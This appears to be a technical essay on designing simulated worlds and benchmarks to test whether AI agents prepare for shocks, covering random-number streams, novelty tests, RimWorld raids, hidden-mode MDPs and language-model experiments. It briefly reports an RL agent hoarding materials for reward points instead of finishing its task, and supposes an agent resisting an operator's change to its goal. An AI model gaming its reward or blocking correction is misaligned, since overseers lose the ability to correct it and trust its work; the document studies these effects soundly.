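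Two agents' worlds can diverge even if they start from the same seed, the number from which a program produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Suppose the town takes all its random numbers from one sequence, and on day 12 Birch's shop asks a second supplier for a quote but Alder's doesn't. The program sets the quoted price using the number that would otherwise have determined whether the bridge fell. Every later event in Birch's world also gets a different number, so the two shops can face different shocks from then on.

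Separate *random-number streams* solve this. The bridge, the customers and the suppliers' quotes each get their own sequence, so an extra quote uses up a number only from the quote sequence. A more robust method calculates each random number from the seed, the type of event and the day. The number for the bridge on day 40 is then the same whatever the agent did on days 1 to 39.

The agent's choices still affect what happens. In the car dealer's world, a formula turns the price and the customer's traits into a probability of buying, and the customer buys if their random number is below that probability. If two dealers meet the same customer, whose number is 0.4, a dealer whose price makes the probability 0.5 gets the sale, while one whose higher price makes it 0.3 does not.

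Matched worlds can also show how one agent responds to different levels of risk. The designer runs the agent in a safe town with a hazard of 0.01 and a risky town with a hazard of 0.05, using the same daily numbers for the bridge. If shocks last one day, every shock in the safe town also occurs in the risky one, which has some additional shocks. Until the first additional shock, the two towns look identical to the agent. If a freshly started agent holds more flour in the risky town during those days, either something leaked the hazard to it or its own randomness made the difference.

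An agent's own randomness can make its results vary considerably. When the shocks came together, two dealers met the same 30 sequences of customers and shocks. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.5 million dollars either side of the average for the dealer that learned nothing, and 31.6 million either side for the dealer that learned its prices. Most of this uncertainty probably came from learning, which can settle on different policies in different runs. Matching the worlds does not remove it, so a researcher still needs many runs of each agent.

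### New events from old parts

An agent trained on many bridge collapses may be prepared only for bridge collapses. *Procedural generation* produces more variety by assembling each shock from parts. With five causes, six goods, four lengths and three degrees of severity, a designer gets 360 different shocks and can keep some of them for testing. An agent can learn how often each part occurs, for instance that imported goods run short more often than local ones, and use this to prepare for combinations it has never seen.

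Nobody has checked every combination, however. Some will be harmless, others will be impossible to survive, and a few may break the world. In GNOME, a simulator that modifies the board game Monopoly, one change gives nearly all the coloured properties the same colour. A player normally has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them, so few players can build, and nobody charges rents high enough to bankrupt the others. Games between the program's standard players often never ended, as the players kept collecting 200 dollars a lap.

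GNOME is part of Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-World Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme tests agents with *novelty*, meaning situations that violate the assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the tests. The agent plays a tournament of, say, 40 games against three standard players. The first nine games are normal, and every game from the tenth onwards includes a change, such as five dice instead of two. The agent's developers have not seen the generator that produces the change, and they don't know which game it will first appear in.

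The main measure is the share of games the agent wins before and after the change. The evaluators also look separately at the last games of the tournament to see how far the agent eventually recovers. The agent must also signal when it is confident that something has changed, which shows whether it noticed and how quickly.

Two related simulators use a grid world modelled on the video game Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials to make an object such as a bow or a pogo stick. DARPA partly funded the first. In *NovelGridworlds*, Goel, Tatiya and colleagues used it to run a planning agent for ten episodes, and introduced a change in the sixth. They recorded whether the agent detected the change, how many steps it took, and how the cost of finishing the task compared with the cost before the change. When fences appeared in the simplest bow-making task, for example, the cost rose by 80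 per cent.

Goel and colleagues also tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning. After a change that doubled the materials the agent got from each object, its reward rose, but its success rate at making the bow fell from 92 to 29 per cent. The agent had earned 10 points in training for collecting an ingredient, and Goel and colleagues suggest that it may have been hoarding materials for the points instead of finishing the bow. Counting an agent's reserves can therefore be misleading, because a large stock may result from the scoring and have no connection to any future need.

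The second simulator, from Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, has a fuller set of measures:

- the success rate before the change
- the immediate fall in the success rate when the change comes
- the time the agent takes to adapt
- the success rate after adapting
- the difference in how long the task takes before and after

In one test, agents suddenly needed an axe to cut down trees. The success rate of an agent that used only reinforcement learning fell from 100 per cent to zero, then recovered to 97 per cent after about 114,000 more training steps. The success rate of an agent that combined planning with learning fell by 69 percentage points and returned to 100 per cent after about 68,000 steps.

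These tests measure adaptation well, but an agent has almost no way to prepare for the changes. One of GNOME's changes expands each of the two tax squares into five, so a player may have to pay 200 dollars several times in one lap. A cash reserve would help, but the change arrives at the start of a new game, when every player's money is reset, so cash saved in earlier games does not carry over. The grid worlds also introduce their changes between episodes. In *NovelGridworlds*, Goel and colleagues leave mid-task changes to future versions.

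The same measures could detect preparation in a different world. If the bridge fell midway through a run of the flour town, Alder's full back room would prevent an immediate fall in profit. The researcher would also have to record what the shop had spent on storage, because a score that starts at the moment of change leaves out the cost of preparing. The agents would also need to have experienced such shocks before.

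### When the world responds to the reserve

Some video games have a *crisis director*, a set of rules that chooses events to suit the state of play. In RimWorld, the player looks after a small group of colonists on a dangerous planet, and the game's director, called the AI storyteller, controls when raiders attack, traders visit and storms arrive. RimWorld Wiki's *AI Storytellers* lists three storytellers. Cassandra Classic gradually increases the danger, with pauses for recovery; Phoebe Chillax leaves long gaps between disasters; and Randy Random ignores pacing.

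The size of an attack depends on a budget of points, which the storyteller spends on raiders. RimWorld Wiki's *Raid points*, a page maintained by players that draws on the game's code, gives the formula:

$$\text{raid points} = (\text{wealth points} + \text{colonist points}) \times \text{difficulty} \times \text{starting factor} \times \text{adaptation factor}$$

Wealth includes everything in the colony's stores, plus buildings at half their value. It is measured in silver, the game's currency, and the first 14,000 adds no wealth points. From there to 400,000, every 161 silver adds about one point. The rate then falls, and wealth above 1,000,000 adds nothing. Each colonist also adds points, from 15 in a poor colony to 140 in one with a wealth of 400,000. The starting factor makes the first 40 days easier.

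RimWorld Wiki's *Wealth management* describes a test showing that a stockpile can make raids larger even when it is useless for defence. A colony with three colonists and about 104,000 silver of wealth received 1,666 beers, worth nearly 20,000 silver. At the standard difficulty, the raid grew from three scythers, which are fighting machines, to four. At the highest difficulty, it grew from 21 scythers to 25 or 26.

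According to the same page, players often exaggerate this effect, which should hardly matter at the standard difficulty or below. The page still advises against overproducing food and suggests giving away or destroying surplus goods. An agent that learned to play well at high difficulty might also keep its stores small. A researcher could then mistake this sensible response to the storyteller for a failure to prepare.

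A raid that grows with the player's wealth is only partly a shock in the sense used here, because the player has some control over its size. The holding rule can show how much this matters. Suppose a director is at work in the flour town, and every sack in the back room makes the bakers need $k$ more sacks when a shock comes. A stored sack then provides only $1 - k$ sacks of real protection, but it still costs one coin a period to store. At a hazard of 0.05 and with the earlier costs, the results are:

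| Extra need per stored sack ($k$) | Best stock (sacks) | Average gain per period over holding nothing (coins) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 |

In general, the reserve is worthless once $k$ reaches $1 - c/(hb)$. Below that point, the director can make the best stock larger while reducing its value. With $k$ at 0.5, the shop needs 60 sacks to get the protection of 30. Shopkeepers in this town have little more than half as much to gain from preparing as those in a town without a director, although counting sacks alone would suggest they have more to gain.

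RimWorld's adaptation factor also weakens the case for reserves, because a colony that suffers for being unprepared faces smaller raids afterward. The factor ranges from 0.4 to 1.47, rising while the colony is doing well and falling when colonists die or collapse from their injuries. At full strength, one death in a small colony can lower it from 1 to 0.8, which makes the next raid a fifth smaller. The town council that refunds part of the shop's penalties has a similar effect.

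Directors also complicate comparisons between matched worlds. Two colonies may share every random number, but the one with the larger stockpile will face a larger raid, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the reserve with the harm from the bigger raid. Goods in a travelling caravan don't count towards the colony's wealth, so a player can keep a reserve there without attracting more raiders. A researcher who counted only the goods at home would miss that reserve.

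RimWorld has settings that remove most of these effects. In its wealth-independent mode, the storyteller uses a fixed schedule of wealth instead of what the colony actually owns. By default, the schedule starts at 10,000 silver and rises to 180,000 after 180 days and 1,000,000 after 720 days. The player can also switch off the adaptation factor, although the number of colonists still affects the size of raids. According to the game's description of the mode, a colony may find it nearly impossible to recover from serious losses, because threats no longer shrink when the colony becomes poorer. This makes the game harsher but more suitable for studying reserves.

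## Tasks and goals that change on a hidden schedule

A shock in the flour town doesn't change the shopkeeper's job, because bakers want flour both before and after the bridge falls. In other worlds the job changes, as when a workshop that makes carts starts to get orders for ploughs. The sequence and timing of these changes follow a *hidden schedule*, which the designer fixes or draws at random and does not show to the agent. The agent can still prepare for its next task if it can estimate what that task might be.

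### Worlds with hidden modes

Researchers usually model an agent's world as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward $r(s, a)$. In an ordinary MDP, the probabilities and rewards stay the same for ever. In a non-stationary MDP they depend on the time $t$:

$$p_t(s' \mid s, a), \qquad r_t(s, a)$$

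This definition allows any change, so researchers add restrictions. Khetarpal and colleagues describe two common ones. The first limits the speed of change, so that the rules at two moments can differ by at most a constant times the time between them. A slow shift in taste from flour to rice fits this restriction, and an agent can cope by following recent sales. The second allows sudden jumps but keeps the rules fixed between them. A bridge collapse is one such jump, but knowing that the rules can jump does not help an agent predict when they will or what the new rules will be.

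*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, by Choi, Yeung and Zhang, presents a *hidden-mode* model, which consists of a small number of ordinary MDPs, called *modes*, that share the same states and actions. Only one mode is active at a time. At each step, the world moves from mode $i$ to mode $j$ with a fixed probability $x_{ij}$, whatever the agent does. The agent sees the state but never the mode.

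Their main example is a lift controller in an office building, with modes for the morning rush, the evening rush and quiet periods. The controller has to infer the mode from the buttons people press. An emergency meeting might change the pattern for a while, but the lifts can't affect when one happens. The town was also a hidden-mode world, and its calm and troubled regimes were the two modes. RimWorld's usual storyteller does not fit the model, because the player's wealth affects the raids.

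Having few modes also makes such a world easier to learn. Choi and colleagues tested a traffic problem with eight states, two actions and three modes. By their formulas, the hidden-mode version has 393 parameters, while a general model with hidden states has 1,152. However, they had to tell the learning program how many modes there were.

### From a belief to a forecast

Suppose a workshop receives one order at a time, and each order needs wood, ore or cloth. The town has two hidden modes, a building boom and ordinary trade:

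| Mode | Wood | Ore | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building boom | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary trade | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

After each order, the mode changes with probability 0.1. The workshop estimates from past orders that the next order has a 0.6 chance of coming during a boom. The chance that the next order will need wood is then $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. The same calculation gives 0.3 for ore and 0.2 for cloth.

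Now a wood order arrives. The workshop first works out how likely it is that the order came from a boom, using Bayes' rule: $0.6 \times 0.7 / 0.5 = 0.84$. It then allows for a change of mode before the next order, which gives $0.84 \times 0.9 + 0.16 \times 0.1 = 0.77$. If $f_t(i)$ is the forecast for mode $i$ before order $o_t$ arrives, and $b_t(i)$ is the belief afterwards, the two steps are

$$b_t(i) = \frac{P(o_t \mid i)\, f_t(i)}{\sum_k P(o_t \mid k)\, f_t(k)}, \qquad f_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i b_t(i)\, x_{ij}$$

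After a second wood order, the belief rises to 0.92 and the forecast to 0.84. The same method applies to the flour town, where one shock raised the chance of troubled times from 12 to 53 per cent. Shocks are ten times as likely in troubled times as in calm ones, so the shock raises the belief to 57 per cent. Because the trouble may already have ended, the forecast for the next day is lower, at 53 per cent.

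Researchers differ over which of these two numbers to call the belief. Ren, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution*, use the probability of the mode that produced the latest observation. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, assume that the mode moves after the observation, so their updated belief is already a forecast of the next mode. The distinction matters when asking an agent how likely a boom is, because after the first wood order the right answer is 0.84 for that order and 0.77 for the next one.

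Ren and colleagues also proved that the best policy in such a world depends only on the visible state and the belief about the mode. The best items to store may therefore differ between two workshops with identical shelves, because different past orders can lead to different beliefs about the mode.

Forecasts are less informative for orders further in the future. After two wood orders, the chance of a boom is 0.84 for the next order, 0.77 for the one after it and 0.55 for the tenth, close to the long-run average of 0.5. Recent orders can justify stocking up on wood for the next few orders, but they are little help in predicting what the workshop will need much later.

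### How long a mode lasts

If a boom ends with probability 0.1 after each order, it lasts ten orders on average, but the most likely length is a single order. Hadoux and colleagues consider this unrealistic for something like a lift controller, which makes a decision every second or so while a rush hour lasts for hours. In their *semi-Markov* version, the world draws a duration whenever a new mode begins and counts down to zero before changing again. The agent sees neither the mode nor the countdown, so it needs a belief $\mu(m, h)$ about both the mode $m$ and the number of steps $h$ left in it:

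$$\mu'(m', h') \propto P(o \mid m')\,\mu(m', h'+1) + \sum_m C(m, m')\,H(m, m', h'+1)\,P(o \mid m)\,\mu(m, 0)$$

The first term covers the case where mode $m'$ was already active and now has one fewer step left. The sum covers the case where an earlier mode $m$ has just ended. $C$ is the probability that $m'$ comes next, and $H$ is the probability of the duration drawn for it.

For preparation, the important difference is that a change can become more likely as a mode gets older. Suppose a boom lasts between 8 and 12 orders, with each length equally likely. The average is still ten:

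| Orders so far in the boom | Chance it ends now, fixed switching | Chance it ends now, drawn duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 1 |

If the length of each boom is drawn at random, an agent that noticed when the boom began can safely keep plenty of wood in the workshop for the first seven orders and then run the stock down. The boom's age is no reason to do this if the chance of switching is the same at every order.

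Hadoux and colleagues show that the two models can represent the same worlds. A designer can convert a model with randomly drawn durations into one with fixed switching probabilities by making a separate copy of each mode for each possible number of steps remaining. Two modes with durations of up to 12 steps could require 24 modes, and unlimited durations would require infinitely many.

### Learning without task labels

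Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *task-agnostic learning* for worlds in which an agent trains on a sequence of tasks without full knowledge of which task it is doing. It may not know when one task ends and another begins. In two other settings they describe, the agent has the task's label during testing. With a label, the workshop would know that it is in a boom, but it would still have to forecast the next mode.

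The survey's standard measures cover performance, forgetting, the transfer of skills between tasks, and the use of memory and computing power. None tracks the materials or money an agent carries from one task to the next. An agent could get full marks for remembering how to build carts even if it had kept no wood.

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) classify a problem as continual reinforcement learning if its best agents never stop learning. They treat learning as a search through a set of simpler policies, so whether a problem qualifies depends on the set chosen. If each policy is a fixed rule for what to store, such as "keep wood" or "keep money", a good workshop keeps switching between them as the town's modes change, and so never stops learning. If the set includes rules that use the forecast, such as "keep wood when a boom is likely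 enough", the workshop can settle on one of these and stop learning. An agent that already knows the town's modes and their probabilities can therefore keep preparing well without learning anything new about how the town works. Most agents have to learn those probabilities first, and how to do so is a separate problem.

### New demands and new goals

In the workshop, what customers order can change, but the goal is always profit. A hidden-mode model can also give each mode a different reward function, so the agent's goal may change too. The same mathematics applies to both cases, although the agent can have very different reasons to store things in each.

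Suppose the flour shop can sell a sack tonight for one coin, which scores one point. From tomorrow, the operator will stop counting coins and award three points for every sack the shop gives to a hungry household. An agent that wants the highest total score will keep the sack until tomorrow, but one that cares only about profit will sell it tonight because it places no value on feeding households. The profit-seeking agent may also try to stop the operator from changing the score, since Bostrom argues that agents have reason to protect their goals.

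Reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise total reward within an episode, so it favours keeping the sack only if the goal changes before the episode ends.

Changes in demand are easier to use than changes in goal for testing whether an agent prepares. An agent running a shop still has the goal of making a profit after customers switch from flour to rice, so if it expected the switch and saved nothing, it probably planned badly. If its goal was about to change, saving nothing could also mean that it did not care about the new goal.

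The best things to store may also depend on the kind of change. To prepare for a change in demand, the shop should keep goods that customers are likely to want, or cash to buy those goods. To prepare for a change of goal, it should keep things that serve several goals. Flour, for example, can earn money or feed households, while a sign advertising low prices only helps with selling.

### The value of a state before the task is known

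If the agent doesn't know its next task, it can work out the value of a state $s$ by averaging over the possible tasks:

$$V(s) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,V_\tau(s)$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the probability of task $\tau$, and $V_\tau(s)$ is the value of state $s$ if that task comes. In the workshop example, before the two wood orders, the chances were 0.5 for wood, 0.3 for ore and 0.2 for cloth. Suppose the workshop can hold only one item. Material that matches the task is worth 10, other material is worth nothing, and money is worth 6 whatever the task, perhaps because the workshop can use it to buy the right material late at a high price.

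| Item held | Wood task | Ore task | Cloth task | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ore | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Cloth | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Money | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Money is the best choice before the customer announces the task, although another item is always better once the task is known. If the workshop could wait for the announcement and then choose an item at no extra cost, it would get 10 every time. By Fisher's formula, the option value of being able to wait is $10 - 6 = 4$.

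Holding wood is better than holding money once the chance of a wood order exceeds 0.6. After the first wood order, the forecast chance is 0.586, so money is still slightly better. After the second, it rises to 0.619, and the workshop should hold wood. If wood arrives so slowly that it can serve only the order after next, the chance for that order is 0.585 and money is better again. An agent that holds money after one wood order and wood after two could therefore be following the odds exactly.

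The workshop's items should be valued as a set, because adding up their separate values can mislead. Suppose the workshop has room for two items and each task uses only one. Wood and ore are worth 8 because they cover 80 per cent of tasks. Wood and money are also worth 8. With room for three items, the workshop can keep one of each material, which is worth 10, and doesn't need money.

### Preparing a home for the next task

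*Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) applies this kind of average to household robots. The robot receives one task at a time, and the home stays as the robot leaves it. If the task is to clear the dining table, the quickest solution may be to move a dirty plate to the desk. Carrying the plate to the sink takes longer but makes it easier to wash later.

The robot chooses the final state $s$ with the lowest total expected cost, from the set $G_\tau$ of states that complete the current task:

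$$s^* = \arg\min_{s \in G_\tau} \left[ V_s(s_0) + \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,V_{\tau'}(s) \right]$$

In this formula, $V$ is a cost, so lower is better. The first term is the cost of getting from the starting state $s_0$ to $s$, and the sum is the expected cost of one further task. If the robot has no current task, it can *prepare* by looking for the state that minimizes the sum.

The sum can take too long to compute while the robot is working, so Dhakal and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. They tested the method in 32 simulated worlds in which a robot moves blocks between coloured regions, with 100 sequences of ten tasks in each:

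| Method | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Ignore future tasks | 827.8 |
| Consider one future task | 785.1 |
| Prepare first, then ignore future tasks | 779.0 |
| Prepare first, then consider one future task | 735.9 |

Robots that considered one future task reduced their costs by 5 per cent, and those that also prepared beforehand reduced them by 11 per cent. The robots that planned ahead without preparing first also made their worlds tidier as they worked, and by the tenth task their costs were close to those of the robots that had prepared.

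However, the formula for preparation gives the robot free time and doesn't count moving the blocks against it. Preparation saved about 49 per task, or 490 over ten tasks. If preparing used up more than that, the robot would have done better to leave the blocks where they were. The possible tasks were also equally likely throughout, with no hidden modes, so the robot never had to revise its forecast.

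Looking only one task ahead can also undervalue things that last. Suppose the workshop will never receive another item after its first, unused material never spoils, and storage is free. If half of all tasks need wood, a piece of wood will almost certainly earn 10 eventually, while money never earns more than 6. The one-task calculation values wood at only 5, so the workshop chooses money.

Later work keeps the same basic method. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) applies it to large homes and still considers only one future task. In *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024), a robot can prepare by adjusting the exact positions of objects, such as by moving a mug from the back of a shelf to the front.

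### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use a similar average to discourage agents from causing unnecessary damage. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box, nobody can later ask it to put flowers in that vase. The researchers therefore give the agent an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible:

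$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s) \sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = E\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a task ten steps away is worth about 0.90, and an impossible task is worth nothing. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1 - \gamma$ before that, and $\beta$ sets the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. In the experiments, each state the agent might have to reach counted as a future task, and $F$ was a neutral assumption that all of them were equally likely.

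An older approach rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the task itself can't be undone. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and once it has lost the reward for that, setting the kitchen on fire doesn't reduce its reward any further. The future-task reward still gives the agent a reason to save the kitchen, because many other tasks depend on it.

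But the reward can also make the agent interfere with other people. In one simulated restaurant, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a customer who will eat it. That would make any future task involving the sushi impossible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In the flour town, a similar agent might buy flour that other shops need. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that this reward depends on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks, so keeping spare flour would increase the reward even if the other shops ran out.

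Krakovna and colleagues reduce the interference by comparing the agent with a *baseline*, usually an imagined copy that has done nothing so far. In a world without randomness, the value of each future task becomes

$$V_i(s, s') = \min\left(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\right)$$

where $s'$ is the state the copy would be in. The customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gains nothing by taking it.

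In the restaurant, agents that computed the reward exactly interfered in every episode when they had no baseline and in none when they had one. These agents also avoided side effects such as breaking a vase or pushing a box into a corner. A version that estimated the reward with a neural network was less reliable. It interfered 0.05 times per episode with the baseline and 0.64 times without it. In the hardest test of side effects, it caused about one per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

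The baseline also removes the incentive to prepare. If a full back room would let the shop complete a future task faster than the copy could, the minimum means the shop gets no credit for being faster. If a bridge collapse would make a task impossible for the copy, the agent gains nothing from having stored enough flour to do it. The household robot, by contrast, benefits whenever it makes a future task easier. An agent with the baseline would need another reason to build a reserve, such as the profit it expects from its main task.

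## Making a future event matter without announcing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model running the flour shop will store flour in case the bridge collapses. If the model has seen nothing to suggest that bridges in this town fall, it has no reason to store any, and the researcher can't judge its foresight from an empty back room. So the researcher adds "The bridge may collapse this month" to the morning screen, and the model fills the back room. But the screen normally lists only stock, cash and sales, so the warning stands out, and the model may simply be following a hint.

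Experimental economists call this an *experimenter demand effect*, in which participants do what they think the experimenter wants. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists minimising such effects and avoiding deception among the basic principles of experimental design. With language models, a hint can produce the entire result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes classic psychology experiments run on language-model agents. Some of the well-known effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. An agent that stores flour after reading the word "collapse" may likewise be completing a familiar story about a prudent shopkeeper.

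### Hiding the draw but not the odds

A designer can solve this by letting the agent learn the distribution of events but not the outcome drawn from it. The shopkeeper can find out that bridges here fall about once in twenty days and that the bakers then need up to 50 sacks, but not which day the bridge will fall this time. The holding rule uses only the hazard, the costs and the range of sizes, so the shopkeeper can still work out the best stock, which is 40 sacks every day with the earlier costs.

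An agent that knew the draw would keep the back room empty until the evening before the collapse, then store exactly what the bakers would need. On average, it would earn about 124 coins more per period than an agent that held nothing, while the best policy without that knowledge earns 80 more.

This gives the researcher two ways to check for leaks. If the chance of collapse is constant and the draw is secret, the average stock on the evening before a collapse should match the average on other evenings when the bridge is standing. Over enough runs, no agent that knows only the odds can average more than 80 coins. The first check is more practical, because profits vary so much that it would take about ten ninety-day runs to distinguish an excess of 44 coins a period from luck.

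### Ways to learn the odds

An agent that remembers earlier episodes, or trains on them, can learn the odds without any text mentioning bridges. But this is slow when shocks are rare, and experience may not affect choices in the same way as stated odds. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, describe how people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Just after a rare event, they give it even less, with a low point about three trials later. Their sensitivity then rises to a peak 12 to 15 trials after the event. A shopkeeper with this habit would be least careful three days after a collapse, so a researcher who counted sacks only then would be misled.

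Language models' choices also depend on how they learn the odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models the same gambles in two forms, either stating the odds, such as a 70 per cent chance of $100, or listing 20 or 100 past outcomes. All the models chose somewhat differently between the two forms. The difference was modest for the leading reasoning models, which their developers had trained on mathematical reasoning, and large for conversational models. Many models chose more rationally with 100 outcomes than with 20. These were single gambles with nothing to store, but if a designer states the odds in one town and lets agents discover them in another, a difference in stock may come from the format and not from the agents' expectations about bridges.

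Smaller shocks within a run can teach an agent about larger ones. Suppose the designer picks a hazard of 0.01 or 0.05 for each run, with equal probability, and makes harmless late deliveries four times as common as collapses. A late delivery then has a daily chance of 0.04 in the safe town and 0.20 in the risky one. A shopkeeper that knows this generator can learn a lot in twenty days without seeing a single collapse:

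| What the agent has seen | Chance that the town is risky | Best stock (sacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 33 |
| Twenty days without a collapse, in a town with no late deliveries to learn from | 30% | 27 |
| Twenty days without a collapse, and one late delivery | 6% | 10 |
| Twenty days without a collapse, and four late deliveries | 94% | 39 |

The agent has to know, from earlier runs or from common sense, that late deliveries and collapses are linked. The link also has to be loose, because a late delivery that always came the day before a collapse would amount to an announcement.

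The town can also contain records and warning signs that the shopkeeper has to find, such as a ledger of past deliveries or a letter about cracks in the stonework. The researcher can then check whether the agent opened the ledger before it bought the flour. The designer can also build two towns that differ only in the ledger, which lists one failed delivery in a hundred days in one town and five in the other. If the ledger is the only document in the shop, it is as much of a hint as the line on the screen, so it should sit among tax receipts, recipes and old letters.

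The agent must then find the useful record, which can be hard. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to language-model agents and asked them to forecast 330 events. The agents could search millions of articles published up to the simulated date. Their accuracy improved over time, but even the best agent, GPT-5.5, gave its highest probability to the right answer only 25 per cent of the time. A shopkeeper in a town full of documents may therefore store no flour because it didn't find the ledger or misread it, even if it could have planned well with the information.

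A language model also brings general knowledge to the town, which the designer can't turn off or adjust to match a hazard of 0.05 rather than 0.01. A model may also tend to hold on to things. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of Pokhara Lakeside in Nepal and gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 chosen at random. After 311 steps, the agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money.

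The agents' tendency to hold cash is weak evidence that they were saving for a bad day. Deleting their memories had no detectable effect on any outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while changing the underlying model affected every outcome. The tendency therefore probably came from the model rather than from anything the agents had learned about the town. A designer can distinguish these two sources by choosing odds that go against common sense. For example, stone bridges could fall often, while salt never runs short even though everyone expects it to.

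### Saying what can happen, but not when

A designer can also tell the agent what kind of event is possible without saying when or how often it will happen. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a statement like this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, though the event was a recovery rather than a failure.

Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B could process two jobs a round. A was down for the first two rounds, then recovered and could process six a round. All the agents read a capacity report that was two rounds out of date, so A still appeared to be down after it had recovered.

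The basic instructions already said that capacity could change over time. Some groups also got a 73-word reminder about the age of the report and other existing rules. Others got a 69-word description of what could change, which said that A might start at zero, might recover once to a capacity of six, and would then stay up. It did not give the recovery's time or probability.

In one version of the experiment, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9 per cent of their deadlines with the basic instructions, 51.6 per cent with the reminder and 6.8 per cent with the description. A specific statement that A could come back evidently helped much more than a general warning that things may change.

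The agents in that version could see how many requests had succeeded in the previous round, and some retried A because they had already been using it. To isolate the decision to explore, Ezaki and colleagues had a program send every job to B for two rounds, then let the remaining 12 agents choose. Without the description, neither Luna nor Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in any of 1,152 decisions. With it, the result depended on the layout of the report:

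| Model, with the description | Chose A, compact report | Chose A, expanded report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.4% | 99.3% |

Both layouts contained the same capacities. The expanded one added several details, including a separate observation time for each server. In a further test, these times alone made both models far more likely to try A. The agents apparently needed to connect two facts, that A could recover and that the zero in the report was old.

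If all 12 agents chose B, each had a one-in-six chance of getting its job done that round. Trying A was therefore worthwhile for an agent that put the chance of recovery above about one in six. The instructions gave no probability, so neither choice was clearly a mistake. The same problem would arise in the flour town if the shopkeeper knew only that the bridge *can* fall, because the best stock could then be anything from zero to nearly 50 sacks. The researcher could infer from the shopkeeper's choice how likely it assumes a collapse is, but couldn't call that assumption wrong unless the shopkeeper had some evidence of how often bridges fall.

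Ezaki and colleagues also tested what happened after one agent had used server A successfully. The two servers together could finish eight of the remaining nine agents' jobs. When Haiku agents had the description and saw a record of the success, all nine chose A in every group, so only six jobs finished and B went unused. In a later comparison of five models, the average number of finished jobs ranged from 4.88 to 6.04. If each agent had independently chosen A with the best possible probability, the average would have been 7.40.

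Agents that run on the same model and read the same prompt tend to make the same choice. If twenty shopkeepers read the same warning and all stock up, the researcher has something closer to one observation than to twenty. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average from 6.00 to 7.38 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Giving the whole group the same number did not have this effect.

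The server experiment tests discovery and adaptation but not preparation, because the agents had nothing to store. Saving plays a part in *EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated economy whose households and firms run on GPT-4o-mini, but the cue is much stronger. From March 2020 in the simulation, Liu and colleagues told every agent in its prompt that the United States had declared a national emergency over COVID-19, and changed nothing else. Unemployment rose sharply and, through 2021, stayed higher than in a run without the cue. In their written reflections, households moved towards precautionary saving and considered finding other sources of income.

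This supports Liu and colleagues' claim that a sentence in a prompt can introduce a shock into a simulated economy, but it is much weaker evidence that agents prepare for one. GPT-4o-mini came out four years after the declaration, so its training data probably covered what followed. The program also uses a formula to lower an agent's spending when its confidence is low and its economic sentiment is negative, so some of the saving may come from the code. And the evidence for precautionary saving is what the agents wrote, not a measured reserve.

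A better test would use two safe towns and two risky ones, and include the sentence in only one of each. If the sentence adds 20 sacks to the stock in both kinds of town, the shopkeeper is probably reacting to the words. If the stock falls to zero in the safe town and settles near 40 in the risky one, the shopkeeper is using evidence from the town itself.

### Consequences that bind

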